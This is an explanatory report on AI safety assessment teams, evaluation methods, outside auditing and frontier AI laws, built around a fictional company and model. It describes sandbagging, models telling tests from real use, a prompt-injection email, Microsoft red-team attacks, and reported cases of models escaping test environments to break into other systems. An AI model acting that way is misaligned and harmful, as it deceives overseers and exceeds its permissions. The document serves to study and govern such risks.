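# How AI companies build safety and security assessment teams, and the outside bodies that check them

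## What an AI safety assessment is and who carries it out

An AI safety assessment is a structured examination of an AI model, a product built on it, or the company that makes them, to find out what harm the technology could cause and how well the company's precautions would prevent it. The models are general-purpose ones, mainly the large language models behind chatbots, which write text and computer code and increasingly operate other software. Developers do most of this work themselves, before and after release, and sometimes bring in outsiders. Companies base decisions on the results. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

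### Five kinds of assessment

Suppose a fictional company, Northgate, has trained a language model, Heron, and plans to sell it as an office assistant. Someone at Northgate worries that Heron could help a criminal break into a corporate network. Assessing that risk requires several different tests, and their results are easy to confuse.

A **capability evaluation** measures whether Heron can do a task. Testers set it practice break-ins on networks built for the purpose and count how many it completes. They need a version of Heron without the training that makes it refuse, because a refusal would be scored as a failure. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside scrutiny of AI developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say assessors should get such versions. Even then, the score is only a lower bound on Heron's ability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*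 (2025) separates competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is showing it, and testers only see performance. A clumsy prompt or a missing tool can hide an ability, and so can "sandbagging", where a model performs below its real level. Three successes in forty attempts would therefore give Northgate strong evidence that Heron can carry out such break-ins, but forty failures would be weaker evidence that it can't.

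A **propensity evaluation** measures what Heron tends to do when it has several options. The testers might give it a dull maintenance job, leave an administrator's password in a nearby file, and see whether Heron uses it without asking. A system's tendencies can differ from its abilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system that communicates well but has little tendency to manipulate, which makes it less likely to succeed at persuasion.

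Propensities are also harder to put on a scale. Capability tests often use a logistic curve, which in its simplest form gives the chance of success as $1/(1+e^{-(\theta-b)})$, where $\theta$ is the model's ability and $b$ is the task's difficulty. More ability always raises that chance, but more caution can lower it. An office assistant with too little caution deletes the wrong files, and one with too much asks permission for every click. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) therefore describes a "bi-logistic" model that gives each task a lower and an upper bound, between which the AI's propensity should ideally fall. The first study to use the method covered only four traits (risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red or blue, and a tendency to give opinions on subjects one knows nothing about), so it can't yet tell Northgate whether Heron will misuse a password.

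For a **safeguard test**, Northgate restores the precautions it removed for the capability evaluation: the model's training to refuse, the filters on inputs and outputs, and the monitoring of accounts. Testers then try to get the model to help with a break-in anyway. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, companies usually check first whether a model crosses a capability threshold. If it does, they add safeguards and assess whether those are good enough. Readers will find a published result hard to interpret without knowing whether the safeguards were on during testing.

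**Red teaming** is a method that can serve any of these purposes. People or programs play an attacker, or a careless user, and look for failures. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from benchmarking, which means running a fixed set of questions and comparing scores. A benchmark can only measure harms that somebody has already thought of. Red teaming can also find new ones, but Bengio and colleagues point out that what it finds depends on the team's make-up and instructions, the number of rounds and the tools available to the model. They add that finding no risks does not show that the risks are low.

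An **audit** checks a claim or checks compliance with a standard. If Northgate announces that it tested Heron's hacking ability and that the model stayed below the company's danger threshold, an auditor checks whether the tested model was the one on sale, whether the logs match the reported scores, and whether the threshold makes sense. The auditor needs non-public information and must be independent of the company. In much of the literature, "audit" can mean almost any outside test, or even an internal review. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that, by the strict definition, auditing of the leading developers did not yet exist, although they counted a few early reviews as meeting the lowest of their proposed assurance levels.

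### The model, the product and the company

Heron the model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs. Customers use it only through a product (called a "system" in the technical literature) that combines the model with an interface, filters, stored instructions, and perhaps access to email. The product is part of a company, which also has other models, computers, staff, and rules about who may approve a release.

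Suppose an outside assessor spends three weeks testing Heron and correctly finds that its safeguards stop every attempt to get hacking help. Northgate stores Heron's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, on a research cluster where dozens of contractors have accounts. A thief copies the weights and runs Heron at home with no filters or monitoring. The assessor's report is still accurate about Northgate's service, but the safeguards it describes don't protect anyone from the thief's copy.

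Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, meaning a conclusion about the whole that rests on a sound finding about one part. They note that at least two leading AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen. They also describe other ways to make the same error. A company may run a riskier, unreleased model internally while the assessor examines the flagship. It may relax a filter or connect a new tool a week after the test. Components that are safe separately may also do harm together, as when a user spreads a dangerous request over several innocent-looking chats. The error can also overstate the risk, as when an assessor finds a model worrying but overlooks strong controls that keep the risk low.

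They conclude from this that the company is the right thing to audit. The reasoning seems sound, but the paper advocates a new auditing industry, and several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI models. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members would be audited, leaves broader auditing out of its account of third-party assessment. Practice has so far been closer to the Forum's version. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that outside assessments dealt mostly with technical systems, often only the model, and seldom with how a company makes decisions about risk.

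### Who assesses, and what they get to see

In a first-party assessment, the developer's internal assessment team tests the model. In a third-party assessment, an outside assessor tests it. This can be a non-profit, a firm or a government body that the developer does not own. The internal team knows the model and can open any file, but it works for the company that wants to release the model. Outside assessors are easier to believe, but they usually have much less access.

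Outsiders who take part in an assessment do not always check the developer's work. The Frontier Model Forum sorts third-party work into three functions: confirming the developer's results by repeating tests or reviewing the reasoning, testing the model with the assessors' own methods, and supplementing the internal team with expertise it lacks. A biologist whom Northgate hires to write test questions serves the third function, but she has not verified any of Northgate's claims. The phrase "third-party testing" in a system card (the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests) could refer to any of the three.

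Access also affects what an assessor can conclude. The usual terms for access come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) added "outside-the-box".

| Kind of access | What the assessor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and reads outputs | Test sets and hand-written attacks |
| Gray-box | Also sees some inner workings, such as the probabilities behind each chosen word | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
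| White-box | Has the full model: its weights, its internal signals, and the means to train it further | Far more efficient automated attacks, study of the model's inner mechanisms, and retraining that brings out dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Reads documents, code, training data and internal test results | Checks on the developer's methods and data, and better-aimed tests |

Outside-the-box access is independent of the other kinds, rather than a step beyond white-box access. An assessor could read all of Northgate's internal test reports but only be able to chat with Heron, or have Heron's weights but know nothing about its training data.

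Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testing alone cannot support a rigorous audit. There are too many possible inputs to cover, an assessor cannot separate what the model does from what a filter does, and a developer who knows the tests can tune the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. They respond to the objection that deeper access increases the risk of leaks by arguing that a developer can let assessors run any procedure on the model without letting them copy it.

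*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) seems right to treat black-box access as the minimum for every audit, because it yields evidence about the system itself, which paperwork does not. The paper also holds that black-box results are certain to match how the system behaves in practice. That claim is less convincing now, because Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish a test from real use. Microsoft's red team has found that simple hand-written attacks often work as well as methods that need the model's internals. Black-box testing may therefore find many of the failures that an ordinary criminal would find, but it provides much weaker evidence that a failure does not exist.

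Researchers define these access labels differently. Brundage and colleagues' glossarylists a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes out before answering, under gray-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, say it can be part of black-box access. It is therefore safer to ask for a list of what the assessor actually had. Charnock and colleagues also count time as a separate dimension, which makes sense because a few days leave little room to design new tests or repeat the ones that went wrong. Two outside assessors, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

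### Safety and security

Engineers generally use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against attackers. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the text, shows whether noise has garbled the message. It does not protect against a forger, who, unlike noise, can adapt by changing the text and computing a new checksum to match. The sender needs a secret key to guard against forgery.

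In AI models, safety failures and security failures often cause each other. Suppose a stranger sends a Heron customer an email with a hidden instruction to forward the customer's files. Heron cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from other text it reads, so it follows the hidden one. This is a security attack, but it works because of a flaw in how the model behaves. A team that tested only for accidents, or only the company's servers, would miss it. Companies therefore have a practical reason to assess safety and security together, though the two require different skills.

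Authors disagree on whether misuse is a safety or a security problem. Lin and colleagues class a deliberate attempt to get past a chatbot's filters as a security problem. Bengio and colleagues include malicious misuse under safety, and reserve "security" for resistance to technical interference such as cyberattacks or leaks. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) warns that loose use of such terms can give people false assurance about what a developer has established. For example, a claim that Heron is "safe" may or may not cover protection against thieves.

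Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* describes English as one of the few languages that separate them. In China's national standard for generative AI services, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the drafters used "security" in the English title. Translators at Georgetown University chose "safety" in most places because they judged that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems. The standard tells providers to check a model's answers for harmful content and to inspect the model for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change its behaviour, and it uses *anquan* for both.

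### A short history

Researchers were attacking machine learning long before chatbots. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field, traces the first work to 2004 and corrects a common belief that it began in 2014. The attacks it describes either corrupt the data a model learns from or disguise an input so that the trained model misclassifies it. Companies took up the problem later. Microsoft formally set up its AI red team in 2018 to look for ordinary security flaws and disguised inputs. Harmful content became a large part of its work only afterwards.

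Specialist evaluators of language models appeared at the same time as the models. METR, then a project of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, posted an account of its evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude on 17 March 2023. Britain and the United States each announced a government AI safety institute around the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Both institutes have since tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that leading Chinese institutions instead launched an association, the China AI Safety & Development Association, at the Paris summit in early 2025 and presented it as the country's counterpart to the institutes abroad.

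## What laws and public pledges require companies to test

Until recently, developers decided for themselves whether to test a model. By December 2026, California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act were in force and required the largest developers to assess their models for catastrophic harm. Laws in New York and Illinois start to apply in 2027. None of these laws requires a company to wait for official approval before it releases a model. The American laws let the developer choose its tests, but it must write down how it assesses risk, follow that process, and publish a summary of the results.

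### California

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers "frontier developers". The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines these as developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later modifications. If Northgate used 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations to train Heron originally and another 0.2 × 10²⁶ to refine it, Heron is a frontier model. If Northgate and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million the year before, Northgate is a "large frontier developer" and has much heavier duties.

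A large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the protection of its weights, and the risks of using its models inside the company. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, which can be part of a system card. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of internal use, normally every three months. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, and a developer that doesn't follow its own framework is in violation. If Northgate promises in its framework to retest Heron every six months, it is then legally required to do so. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report and report incidents, but the penalty clause names only large developers.

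SB 53 deals only with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, evading its developer's control, or carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight. Northgate's original worry, a criminal who uses Heron to break into a corporate network, probably falls outside this definition because the criminal is overseeing the attack, so a programme that tested only what the law covers would probably miss it.

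SB 53 does not require outside assessment. A company has to describe in its framework its approach to "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks", and the summary it publishes with a model has to include "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". It seems a company can lawfully report that none were involved. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

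Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition usually excludes cases where a model escapes a test environment and breaks into another company's computers, unless somebody is hurt or the model deceived its developer in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. After several such break-ins in 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to widen the definition, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

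Under the law, employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, such as members of the internal assessment team, may take evidence of a serious danger to the Attorney General, and the company may not punish them for it. A large developer must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the disclosures with its officers and directors each quarter.

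### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that bring it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Developers of frontier models will have to file disclosures, publish risk-management documents and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* (2026) notes that the heaviest duties again fall on large developers. The state's Department of Financial Services writes the detailed rules and enforces them.

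Sources conflict on whether New York requires an outside audit. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) says the state requires one audit, when a developer becomes large enough for the law to cover it. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), calls Illinois the first state to mandate independent audits of frontier developers, which implies that New York does not. The lawyers are more likely to be right, since New York's amendments followed a California law that has no audit requirement, but a developer should check the statute before January.

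Illinois passed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in 2026, with the same computing power and revenue thresholds as California's law. National Law Review's *Client Alert- Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) says most of the act's duties, including yearly outside audits, begin on 1 January 2028. A ban on false statements about catastrophic risk takes effect a year earlier. The developer will publish a redacted summary of each audit and send the full report to the state's emergency agency and its Attorney General, who enforces the law. The auditor checks only whether the company followed its own safety framework, so Northgate could pass by fully following a weak one.

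### The European Union

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their models by state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The law presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission enforces it through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

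The EU's AI Act does not require outside testing: Article 55 does not specify who does the testing, and the preamble accepts "internal or independent external testing". The Act's Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, goes further. Signatories to its safety and security chapter commit to having "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own staff. This difference between the Act and the Code explains why accounts of the European rules conflict. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that the Act recommends outside evaluators without requiring them, while others hold that Europe does require them.

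The Code makes outside evaluation the default for signatories, with two exceptions. A signatory may skip it if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. It may also do so if it searched early for evaluators and could not appoint anyone qualified; the Code's example of a search is a public call open for 20 business days. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A company that hasn't signed can rely on its own tests if it persuades the Commission that they are adequate. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

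The chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It covers help given to human attackers, so in Europe Northgate would have to test for something close to its original worry. Northgate would also have to send the AI Office a report on Heron by the time it put the model on the market.

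The Commission can also run its own evaluations. In comments on draft enforcement rules, the Future of Life Institute (2026) notes that the draft would give officials the same levels of access as the provider's own employees, including access to model weights and hosting infrastructure. If the final rules keep that wording, a company will need a secure way to let officials work on the model itself.

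### Federal steps and the White House accord

The US federal government has kept to voluntary measures. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary testing of frontier models, with a focus on cyber capabilities. The order contains no computing threshold and lets the director of the National Security Agency choose which models to test (Mondaq, *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, 2026). In August officials went through a framework for the order with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies, then declined to publish it (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Companies outside those discussions can hardly design tests to meet a framework they have not read. Smaller developers complained, and in September a coalition of advocacy groups asked for the framework's release (Americans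 for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

On 29 September President Donald Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives lead or help lead Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, sets out four layers of control:

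- The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and makes sure they do not hack systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

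Under the accord, the outside assessor again checks controls, which a firm could probably do by reading logs and interviewing staff, without trying to make a model misbehave. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out that it has no penalties and leaves open who picks the auditors and what standards they apply.

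SB 53 may still give the pledge some legal force. If a signatory copies the third layer into its California framework, the company must carry it out. If the company claims an outside audit that never took place, it risks a penalty for making a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

### California's independent verification organisations

In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on who may audit AI, described in Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). Neither requires a developer to commission an audit. AB 1405 applies to anyone who sells audits of compliance with California law. From 2029 they must register with the state, and they may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, was responsible at the company for the subject of the audit. SB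 813 adds a voluntary tier of "independent verification organizations", which the state designates for their expertise in assessing AI risk. Officials must publish the criteria for designation by 1 May 2027.

An audit under SB 813 gives companies a modest legal benefit. If somebody sues over harm from a model, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to the legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version offered much more protection by requiring courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. That would have given companies a strong motive to look for a lenient certifier.

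Audits may become mandatory. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to undergo them. On 18 November 2026 he released an expert panel's recommendations, which would require companies to undergo independent testing from training through deployment. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the panel also suggests that the state license auditors and consider assigning evaluations to them, so that companies no longer choose who examines them. Other proposals would cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and let officials order a dangerous model shut down. None of these proposals is law, and the legislature returns on 7 December.

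### Mandates or self-policing

Supporters of mandates point first to the conflict of interest in companies testing their own models. In its *Position Statement*, interface, a European think tank, compares internal assessment to providers "writing their own tests and subsequently grading themselves", and asks why the EU requires outside assessment for syringes and boilers but not for AI models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators, and that only legal mandates for outside evaluation would change this. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI objects to disclosures that depend on goodwill.

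In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored companies on the eight commitments they made in 2023, counting only what the companies disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and scores varied widely. A company that kept a commitment without disclosing it would have lost points, but outsiders can't tell such a company apart from one that broke its commitment.

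The Trump administration argues that the companies know the technology best and have every reason to control it. "These people are not 12-year-olds," a White House official told Curi, adding that companies that find the situation dire are free to throttle their own models. The administration also objects to a patchwork of state laws. A December 2025 executive order directs agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has called outside assessments "pseudoscience", according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. TechNet, an industry coalition, opposed the Illinois audits because private auditors would have to make "highly subjective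 determinations".

The companies' expertise is a good reason for them to do most of the testing, but not for leaving the results unchecked. Sacks has a point about the state of the science, which evaluators themselves call immature, but the companies' own tests rest on the same science. TechNet's objection seems stronger. An auditor can be fairly objective about whether Northgate ran the tests it promised, but much less so about whether Heron is safe enough to sell. Illinois mostly requires auditors to check whether companies did what they promised, so a company with a weak framework can still pass.

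Some supporters of outside assessment also worry about badly designed mandates. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that such mandates could protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law on hiring software audits, which seems to have been too narrow to change what employers did.

### What the duties mean for staffing

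A company in Northgate's position needs people for each of the following jobs, though one person may hold several.

| Duty | Where it comes from | Staff function |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | California; New York from 2027; Illinois from 2028; EU Code | An owner who tracks every promise in it and keeps proof of compliance |
| Assess each new frontier model and report the results | California; EU Act and Code | Testers, and an editor who checks the published summary against their records |
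| Assess models that staff use internally | California | A tester who starts before employees get the model, and someone to file the summaries |
| Report serious incidents | California, 15 days; New York from 2027 and Illinois from 2028, 72 hours | An on-call lead with authority to file a report |
| Let staff raise concerns safely | California; Illinois from 2028 | A person outside the assessment team's chain of command who runs the anonymous channel |
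| Have outsiders test the model | EU Code, with exceptions | A liaison who begins the search early and arranges access |
| Have outsiders audit compliance or controls | Illinois from 2028; White House accord (voluntary) | An audit coordinator who can produce logs and test records |
| Check that controls work and report to the board | White House accord (voluntary) | Internal auditors who do not run the controls, and a secretary to the board committee |

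## Giving the internal team its mandate and authority

Under the laws described above, Northgate has to test Heron and publish a summary of the results, but it can decide how much power the testers have. It could meet every reporting duty with a team that gets the model late, answers to the head of sales, and finishes its report after the launch. So before hiring anyone, Northgate needs to decide which risks and products the team covers, where it sits in the company, whom it reports to, what it may see, and whether it can delay a release.

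### The founding decisions

The law sets the minimum list of risks, which is the four in the European code plus the risks of using Heron inside the company. Northgate should add any other risks its product makes likely, such as the corporate break-ins that California's definition probably leaves out.

Products are harder to list because they keep changing. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* instead lists events that trigger an assessment, including the planned release of any frontier model, a big jump in the abilities of a system that only staff use, and a significant change in how customers can use an existing model. If Northgate connected Heron to customers' email, that would probably count as such a change. When it is unclear whether the rules cover a model, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides, so a product manager can't settle the question alone.

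The team should be separate from the groups that train and sell Heron, and its head should report to an executive who has no launch date to meet. In a small company, the head may have to report to the chief executive, who does have a launch date to meet, so a second reporting line to a board member matters more there.

OpenAI's terms for outside assessors are a useful minimum for what an internal team may see, since it would be odd for a company's own testers to get less access than outsiders. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company will give the assessors model checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, and technical documents, and will let them talk to the engineers responsible.

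The last decision is whether the testers can veto a model at the release gate or only give advice. The gate is a point in development that a model may pass only after a named person or body has accepted the assessment. A veto is hard to ignore, but testers who would be blamed for a disaster and get no credit for a sale may refuse whenever they are unsure. Executives who dislike the veto can also replace the person who holds it. If the testers can only give advice, an executive can disregard it without leaving a record.

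A hold seems better than either: the head of the team can stop a release, and only a named executive can lift the hold, in writing, with reasons that go to the board. The executive still decides whether to release, but has to do so explicitly.

### Three ways to arrange the testers

Northgate could put all its testers in one central team, place them in the product groups, or split the work, with a central team setting the methods and doing the specialist work while product groups run the routine tests. The ratings below are based on each tester's workload and incentives, not on an experiment.

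| | One central team | Testers inside product groups | Central team serving product groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow when several launches coincide | Fast, because testers know the launch plan | Fast for routine tests, slower for specialist ones |
| Depth | Deep on the model and on rare risks, shallow on each product | Deep on the product, shallow on subjects such as biology | Deep on both if the product groups share what they know |
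| Consistency | High | Low, because each group sets its own thresholds | High for shared tests, lower for the rest |
| Freedom from commercial pressure | Strong if the team reports outside the product groups | Weak, because the tester's manager owns the launch date | Fairly strong at the centre, weak in the product groups |

Northgate has one model and a handful of products, so it should probably start with a central team and let product groups take over routine tests once there are more launches than that team can cover.

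A company can also divide the work by subject. In early 2025, OpenAI (2025) described a single "preparedness" team that forecast and measured dangerous capabilities, alongside research teams that worked on the models' reliability and platform teams that monitored how customers used the models. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team and given its work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) notes that nobody disputes the division by subject, and argues that no single team now has a complete view.

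Suppose one Northgate group finds that Heron can break into a poorly defended network, and another finds that it sometimes ignores an instruction to stop. Each group could reasonably pass the model on its own findings, and only somebody who read both reports would see the danger. At OpenAI that person is presumably Jain, so catching the danger depends largely on whether she has the time and staff to consider the findings together.

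### Microsoft's AI Red Team

Microsoft's AI Red Team is the best-documented example of a central team that serves product groups. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar formed it in 2018 from cybersecurity experts. Other Microsoft researchers, led by Forough Poursabzi, were studying whether generative AI could harm people even without a security breach. According to Ray's *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, the two groups then merged, and the combined team remains separate from the people who build the technology.

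By October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products. Most of the growth in its work followed the release of ChatGPT in 2022, when Microsoft began adding language models to much of its software. Testing everything by hand became impractical, so the team built PyRIT, a free tool that generates attacks, sends them to a model and scores the answers.

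Bullwinkel and colleagues describe each operation in the same five parts. In one case, the *system* was a video-processing application and the *actor* was a malicious user. The *tactics, techniques and procedures*, meaning the steps of the attack, were to scan the service and then upload a specially written video file. The *weakness* was an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video tool, which let the file send requests to Microsoft's internal network. The *impact* was that the user could gain privileges they should not have. The product's developers updated FFmpeg and cut it off from the network. The actor can also be harmless, such as when testers in another operation played a distressed person asking a chatbot for help.

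The paper draws eight lessons from this work:

1. Start with what the product can do and where people will use it. A small model may not understand a request hidden in an unusual encoding, so testing it for that attack wastes time.
2. Simple attacks work, especially in combination. In one operation, testers used hand-written prompts in a less common language to find the names of internal functions, then made the product write a script that called them, and used it to extract private data.
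3. Red teaming differs from benchmarking, which other Microsoft teams do. The red team once connected a model to speech software to see whether it could run a scam by voice.
4. Automation helps a team cover more risks, and shows how often a failure occurs.
5. People remain necessary. Only specialists can reliably judge answers about medicine or weapons, and testers who read disturbing material need support.
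6. Harmful content is common but hard to measure. To check an image generator for gender bias, testers sent it each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand.
7. Language models make existing security flaws worse and introduce new ones.
8. The work is never complete. Repeated rounds of attack and repair can only make a successful attack cost more than it is worth.

The lessons suggest that Northgate's team should have a mandate covering the finished product, including its ordinary software, and should assess the product again after each fix.

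Microsoft does not appear to have given the team authority over launches. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the team's task is only to identify risks, while product teams have the resources to fix them. Neither their paper nor Microsoft's summary of it mentions a power to block a release. In Ray's account, findings go first to a separate measurement team, which estimates how serious each problem is, and then to other groups.

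This division helps because testers who don't have to fix a flaw have less reason to play it down. But it works only if someone else acts on the findings, and the paper has no figures on how many problems product teams fixed before launch. A company that copies this model still has to decide who can delay a release.

### Who decides at the leading developers

Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after a government summit in Seoul in 2024, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). These documents are the main public evidence of who makes the decisions.

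OpenAI's framework is the most explicit about the limits of its advisers' power. Under the 2025 version, staff put their test results into a Capabilities Report, and the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. If it has, the group reads a separate report on the safeguards and recommends release, more testing or stronger precautions. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can do so without the group, which the framework says cannot "filibuster". OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms.

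The board can reverse the leadership's decision, but the framework gives the advisory group no right to appeal to the board. The strongest formal check is the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* established the committee as independent of management, with Zico Kolter as chair. Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reports that the committee can delay a release until the model meets safety criteria.

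OpenAI has been changing these rules since July 2026, when its unreleased models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In August it said it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) required a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before release to customers. The company also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet OpenAI's safety standards. The new text is vaguer about who decides, since conclusions "may be reviewed with" the advisory group, which reviewed every covered release under the 2025 framework.

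Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, has been able to request outside review of Anthropic's periodic risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi also lists the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust as veto points for big advances in capability. He adds that the company can change the policy at any time, so outsiders mostly have to trust Anthropic. The company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. An earlier version had a firmer rule that Anthropic would pause development if it could not put adequate precautions in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

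Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Chief executive Dario Amodei announced the decision in an essay. The pause is good evidence that the company can hold back releases when its chief executive wants to, but much weaker evidence that its testers could force it to.

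Google DeepMind and Meta also keep the decision inside the company. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind assigned internal councils to approve its response to a dangerous capability. Meta's framework from the same month left the judgement to senior decision-makers.

### How a team loses its authority

A company can weaken a team without changing its formal powers by narrowing the range of risks it covers. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* and said it would handle the risk through rules for its models' behaviour, bans on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse. It brought harmful manipulation back in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, but it calls its approach "exploratory" and prefers to monitor for manipulation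 after release. There is a reason for this, because an influence campaign depends on scale and audience, which a laboratory test can't easily reproduce. But the team has little basis for delaying a launch over a risk that the company plans to look for after release.

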